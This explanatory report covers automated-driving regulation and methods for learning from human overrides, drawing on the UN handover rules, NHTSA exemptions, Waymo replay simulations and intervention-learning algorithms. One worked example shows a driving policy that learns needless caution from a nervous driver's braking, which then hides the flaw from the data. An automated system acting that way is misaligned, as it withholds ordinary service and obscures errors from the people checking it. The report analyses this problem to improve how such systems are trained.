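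GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal in which SAE noted that ADSF-2 features may be present in vehicles with human users. The division between feature types is therefore different from the division between vehicles with and without a steering wheel. A private car could drive itself on the motorway while its owner slept and still have a wheel for the country road afterwards. The same proposal would require both types of feature to aim to stop somewhere safe, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving the conditions they were designed for.

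A vehicle without a wheel can't use ADSF-1, because the fallback user would have no controls to take over. It can use ADSF-2, and at the same meeting the forum amended about 90 older regulations so that they also work for vehicles without traditional controls. One of the earlier proposals, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), concerned the steering regulation that limits the override force to 50 newtons.

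The rules on user inputs mainly cover the safe handover of the driving task. They provide for a deactivation procedure instead of an instant switch-off, and the system must check whether the user is suitably engaged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports checking that a fallback user is "awake" and "correctly seated" but wants clearer definitions. It also warns that poor light and glasses can interfere with the cameras.

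The adopted wording leaves some doubt about what happens when a user asks to take over from an ADSF-2 feature. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC argued in September 2026 that readers could take it to mean that the system must begin deactivation whenever the user requests it. They proposed several changes, which GlobalAutoRegs describes:

- An ADSF-2 feature would start to hand over only if it could assess the user as available to drive.
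- The system would keep safe control until the handover was complete, reduce its own steering and braking gradually as the user took over, and increase them again if the vehicle became unsafe.
- If a user asked to drive but didn't engage properly in time, the system could carry on as before and would have to tell them why.

These changes would protect a sleepy passenger who pulled the wheel by mistake. They would also let the software decide whether an alert person may correct it, which carries the same risk of shared perception errors as suppressing a driver's steering. The question doesn't arise in a vehicle without controls, because no user could count as available to drive.

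The original texts left remote assistance and other topics for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK suggested possible requirements for what a system must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. A new working group was due to first meet in December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so driverless fleets may run for years before common UN rules cover their remote workers.

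### The US position and the vehicles on the road

American law doesn't ban cars without steering wheels outright, but some of its safety standards assume that a car has certain conventional controls. The brake standard for cars, for example, requires a foot control. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), many standards specify hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of the standards apply to unusual vehicle designs, particularly automated ones.

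Until NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards, a company whose vehicle doesn't meet them needs an exemption. In 2020, the agency exempted Nuro's small, slow delivery vehicle, which carries no people. After NHTSA opened one of its exemption programmes to vehicles built in the United States, Zoox applied on 5 June 2025 and received an exemption on 4 August. It began carrying members of the public in Las Vegas the next month. States can add their own conditions, such as permits and plans for dealing with emergency services.

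In June 2025, NHTSA announced a faster procedure for another kind of exemption, which allows a manufacturer to sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. The agency is also working on changes to the standards on gear selection and windscreen defrosting, which assume a human driver.

Adopting GTR 26 didn't directly change any of this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country is expected to start the process of putting such a regulation into national law, and to give written reasons if it decides it can't. In July 2026 the agency also began updating its voluntary guidance, with driverless deployment and remote assistance among the proposed topics. The comment period stays open until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

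It will take a long time to learn from the exempted vehicles whether removing the controls makes travel safer. Suppose 2,500 of them each drive 80,000 kilometres in a year, or 200 million kilometres in total. At the death rate of ordinary American traffic, about 1.5 people would die over that distance, so even if the vehicles were no safer than average, there would be more than a one in five chance of no deaths. Rates of injuries and minor crashes could be compared sooner, but the result might differ from the result for deaths.

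Comparing Zoox with Waymo wouldn't isolate the effect of the steering wheel either, because their vehicles run different software at different speeds on different streets. A better test would compare vehicles with identical software, some without controls and some with controls that stay locked until the vehicle stops. On the arguments so far, locked controls look at least as safe as no controls for a city taxi. They prevent nearly all the interference that removing the controls would prevent, and a police officer can still drive the vehicle off a railway crossing.

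## Can a system learn from overrides that may themselves be mistaken?

Carmakers can use recorded overrides to improve their software. If many drivers brake at the same junction, the car is probably doing something wrong there. But a single override record doesn't show why the driver braked, and what the software should learn depends on the reason.

| Why the driver braked | What the software should learn |
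|---|---|
| The car hadn't detected a pedestrian | To detect and brake for such pedestrians |
| The driver likes a longer gap to the car ahead | To leave this driver a longer gap |
| The driver was turning off to a shop | Nothing |
| The driver mistook a shadow for an animal | Nothing |

Software that treated all four presses as corrections would learn to slow down for shops and shadows.

### Why drivers step in

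*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* reports interviews with 103 Tesla users. Most had both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system that also worked on ordinary streets. Many had overridden FSD Beta because they expected it to fail, for example by turning across oncoming traffic or running a red light. Others overrode it because they were late and wanted to drive faster, disagreed with the route, had a nervous passenger, or enjoyed driving. One driver switched the system off near a woman with a dog, thinking the car probably wouldn't hit them but might make an embarrassingly bad turn.

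Drivers often stepped in before they could find out whether the car would have handled the situation. One driver estimated braking manually 80% of the time when traffic ahead slowed quickly, despite being "pretty sure it would stop". Overriding may be sensible in that situation, because waiting could cause a crash. But the override is a poor training label, because the car may have been about to brake anyway.

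The interviews show the range of reasons but not how common each one is. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, so the users were probably more enthusiastic than average. Wang and Zhou's recordings also showed that many takeovers have no obvious connection to an error.

### Learning a driver's preferred speed

When an override expresses a preference, the car can learn from it without deciding who was right. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, most of whom work for Porsche, tested a speed-control system that does this. The ordinary version of the system uses a map to slow down for bends and for lower speed limits, and it never exceeds the legal limit by itself.

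In the learning version, an algorithm records the driver's speed during each pedal press. It extends the press backwards by half its length, up to three seconds of travel, because people react late. A press lasting 100 metres therefore changes the car's speed from 50 metres earlier. The algorithm then averages the driver's speed with the system's, because people tend to overcorrect, and smooths the result:

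$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v_{\text{system}} + v_{\text{driver}}}{2}$$

If the system drives at 60 km/h and the driver accelerates to 70, the car drives at about 65 the next time it passes that spot. When the driver changes the set speed with the control lever, the algorithm copies the change directly.

The researchers recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance internally, so many were probably colleagues. In a simulator, the participants repeatedly drove the same 4.5 kilometres of country road, first with the ordinary version of the system and then with the learning one. With each version, they made two drives in which they could intervene and one in which they let the system drive, and then rated that version.

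With the learning version, drivers' average rating of the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their overall satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27. The share of time they spent pressing a pedal to intervene fell from 22% to 12%. Everyone tried the learning version last, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the road and the simulator.

The algorithm also learned from accidental presses, and the affected drivers found these mistakes difficult and irritating to undo. The averaging may be one reason. Suppose an accidental press raises the learned speed from 80 to 88 km/h. If the driver slows to 80 on every later drive, the learned speed falls to 84, then 82, then 81.

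Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place. This would exclude most accidental presses, but also a single intervention in which a driver braked for a child the car hadn't detected, so a carmaker would need to examine possible safety errors separately.

A repeated preference isn't necessarily safe either. The learning version could exceed the displayed limit if the driver had done so before, and someone who speeds on the same road every morning shows a consistent preference for speeding there. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, also warns that stored preferences can become out of date and that updates can change what the car can do. If a driver taught the car to slow down earlier because the old software braked late, the car might brake too early after an update fixes the problem.

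### Replaying the scene without the driver

For safety errors, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the human hadn't intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this for test cars with a trained operator behind the wheel:

1. The simulation starts at the moment the operator took over, with the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration.
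2. The software version that was running at the time receives the recorded sensor data, and the simulation computes where the car would have gone.
3. Engineers check whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
4. If it does, a model predicts how that road user would have responded to the car's new path, and the engineers check again for contact.

The model of other road users matters because people react to what the car does. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the car behind never needs to brake. In a replay without the override, the automated car keeps slowing and the car behind, which repeats its recorded motion, drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

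Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix in 2019. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. They counted 29 events with simulated contact and 18 with actual contact, including one in a car without an operator in 2020. The simulations predicted no contact for more than 99.9% of disengagements. In two cases, a collision happened even though the operator took over, but the simulation predicted a somewhat worse one without the operator.

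The result of a replay can depend on a small difference in how quickly another driver is assumed to react. Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The automated car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the driver behind reacts by braking at 6. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the cars stop about 2 metres apart. If the driver takes 2 seconds, they collide with a speed difference of about 22 km/h. An operator who cancelled the braking would have prevented a crash if the reaction time was 2 seconds, but changed nothing important if it was 1.5.

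Waymo's published results use models that produce a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated crashes might not have happened and that some apparently harmless cases might have ended in one, for instance if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest calculating the probability of a crash over a range of human responses. For the car behind in the example, the result would be a probability of collision rather than a yes or no.

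Some assumptions are also judgements about a particular person. In one event, a car in the wrong lane drove towards a Waymo vehicle late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't react, so the replay ended with that car hitting the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. The assumption seems reasonable, but it largely determines the result. Waymo's models are also proprietary, so outsiders would find them hard to check.

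A replay based only on the car's own sensor data can also repeat a silent failure, so engineers would need another source of information about the obstacle, such as the driver's account or a recording from another car.

Waymo also uses these simulations to help decide when its cars are ready to drive without an operator. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company compares the estimated collision rates with those of human drivers, and considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient evidence by itself.

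### Asking people to label the override

A check for collisions can miss other errors. If a car passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare, a replay may show no contact, but a reviewer watching the video would see that the driver was right to step in. A reviewer may also notice that a driver was signalling for an exit, which makes a planned turn more likely than an error.

Drivers can provide some of the labels. In an earlier study by Schwager and others, drivers recorded the reason for each intervention, and the most common was a preference about the car's speed when traffic wasn't affecting it. Later work used those recordings to train software to distinguish voluntary interventions from those the situation required. Drivers know whether they wanted to turn off, but they may not know whether the car was about to brake.

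People are also inconsistent about when an intervention was needed. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot arm failures, five times each, and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel about 100 metres. A label can therefore correctly record that something went wrong but place it at the wrong moment.

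Good records would make overrides easier to label. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends recording what triggered the takeover, what the machine proposed to do, what the human did instead, and the outcome. It also recommends recording the takeover's purpose, because pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish the task.

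### From a correction to new behaviour

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that chooses an action from what the sensors detect. When a policy that only copies recorded human driving makes a small mistake, the car ends up in a position that the recorded drivers rarely got into, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake.

Learning from interventions addresses this by collecting corrections in situations the policy itself causes. The policy drives, and a human takes over when something looks wrong. The car records the situation and the human's action, engineers train the policy on the new data, and the improved policy drives again.

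Early methods trained the policy to copy the human. In DAgger (2011), an expert provides the right action for situations the policy reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. HG-DAgger (2019) lets the human decide when to take over. But if the human swerves too hard, a policy that copies the correction learns to do the same.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF (2024) instead treats the start of an intervention as a penalty. The policy learns to avoid what it was doing just before the human stepped in, but doesn't have to copy what the human did next. This helps when people are good at noticing errors but bad at correcting them. It still goes wrong when the human intervenes without a good reason.

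Suppose a car can either keep its speed or slow down when it passes a pedestrian standing on the pavement. Its driving policy loses 1 point each time the driver intervenes and 0.1 points each time it slows down, for the lost time. None of the pedestrians is about to step out, but a nervous driver brakes on 20% of the passes where the car keeps its speed, and never when it slows down. The policy loses an average of 0.2 points per pass by keeping its speed and 0.1 by slowing down, so it learns to slow down for every pedestrian on the pavement. If the driver braked on only 5% of the passes where the car keeps its speed, the policy would learn to keep its speed.

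Training the car to copy the driver's corrections can have the same effect. If it learns only from moments when the driver intervened, every example of a pedestrian on the pavement includes braking. Adding the 80% of passes where the driver did nothing would show that braking is usually unnecessary.

Excess caution is also hard to detect afterwards. Once the car slows down for every pedestrian, the nervous driver stops intervening, so the policy looks correct in the data. Drivers pressing the accelerator would be evidence against it, but many may just tolerate a slow car.

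### Estimating which corrections to trust

Several recent methods are designed to account for unreliable interventions. Researchers tested most of them on robot arms, where a mistake usually results in a dropped object rather than a crash.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model why a person decides to intervene. They assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and also consider the effort of taking over:

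$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\left(Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c\right)$$

Here $Q_{\text{human}}$ is the value of the human's action, $Q_{\text{expected}}$ is the value of what they expect from the robot, $c$ is the effort, and $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar. If stepping in is worth 2 units more than the expected result and takes 1 unit of effort, the chance of an intervention is 84%. For a plastic jar, where stepping in takes the same effort but is worth only 0.5 units more, the chance is 31%.

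The model also learns from moments when the person does nothing, because these suggest that the robot's behaviour was good enough. It separates what the person expected from what the robot did, so it could in principle recognise a driver who braked because they wrongly thought the car wouldn't. But it assumes that the human usually knows the right action, and a startled driver is less likely to know it than an expert supervising a robot.

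Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, estimate how consistent people's corrections are in each situation. The policy must stay close to the average human action where people agree, but has more freedom where they don't:

$$|\text{policy's action} - \text{average human action}| \le \kappa\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the human actions vary, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the rule is. The robots reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time that a leading earlier method needed. But $\sigma$ is also small when people make the same mistake. If nearly every driver brakes for a shadow that looks like a pothole, the policy copies that mistake closely.

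*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) presents a driving method that trains one policy from human guidance and another that improves through its own experience. In each situation, the method uses the self-taught policy only if its estimated confidence that this policy will outperform the human-guided one is high enough. This can limit the harm from bad corrections, provided the confidence estimate is accurate and the reward reflects safe driving.

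GAINS learns the range of results an action might have and favors actions whose bad results are mildest, rather than estimating how reliable each intervention is. It succeeded 22% more often than RLIF, although in the simulated tests a trained program made the corrections and humans only chose when it made them. Because GAINS favors actions that are less likely to trigger an intervention, it could make a car even more cautious around a nervous driver.

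Penalising the last action before an intervention may also penalise the wrong behaviour. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. The participants tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to one bad action. Their corrections were often worse than a well-trained policy's actions. Drivers in an emergency may behave differently, since a car can become dangerous within a second.

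Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. The policy gets a small bonus for choosing the human's action. This bonus has less influence as interventions become rarer, so the task's result eventually matters more. A separate estimate that excludes the bonus keeps the bonus from also rewarding the mistake that led to the intervention. Trying a doubtful suggestion is reasonable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but a carmaker would have to do it in simulation first.

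### Why disengagement counts mislead

A raw disengagement count includes every override, whatever the reason. In Waymo's data, the simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of disengagements, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or about one every 226 miles. Nearly all of them provide little information about how often the car would have crashed.

Suppose one company's cars have 1,000 disengagements per million miles, one of which prevents a crash, while another company's cars have 100, five of which prevent a crash. The second company looks ten times better on the raw count, but its software would have caused five times as many crashes if operators had not intervened.

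Definitions of a disengagement also differ. Schwall and colleagues count every time the automated mode switches off, but note that under certain California rules, only some safety-related cases count. Two companies can therefore report very different numbers for similar cars. A company that tests on busy streets will also probably have more disengagements than one that tests on empty roads.

Judging companies by how often their operators take over would encourage them to tell operators to wait longer before doing so, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous. Any count of takeovers also leaves out the errors that nobody corrected.

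Counting both actual crashes and the overrides that probably prevented one is more informative, but the count depends on the simulation's assumptions. Serious crashes are also rare. None of Waymo's 47 actual or simulated contacts was likely to cause severe injuries, and Schwall and colleagues say 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often such crashes would occur.
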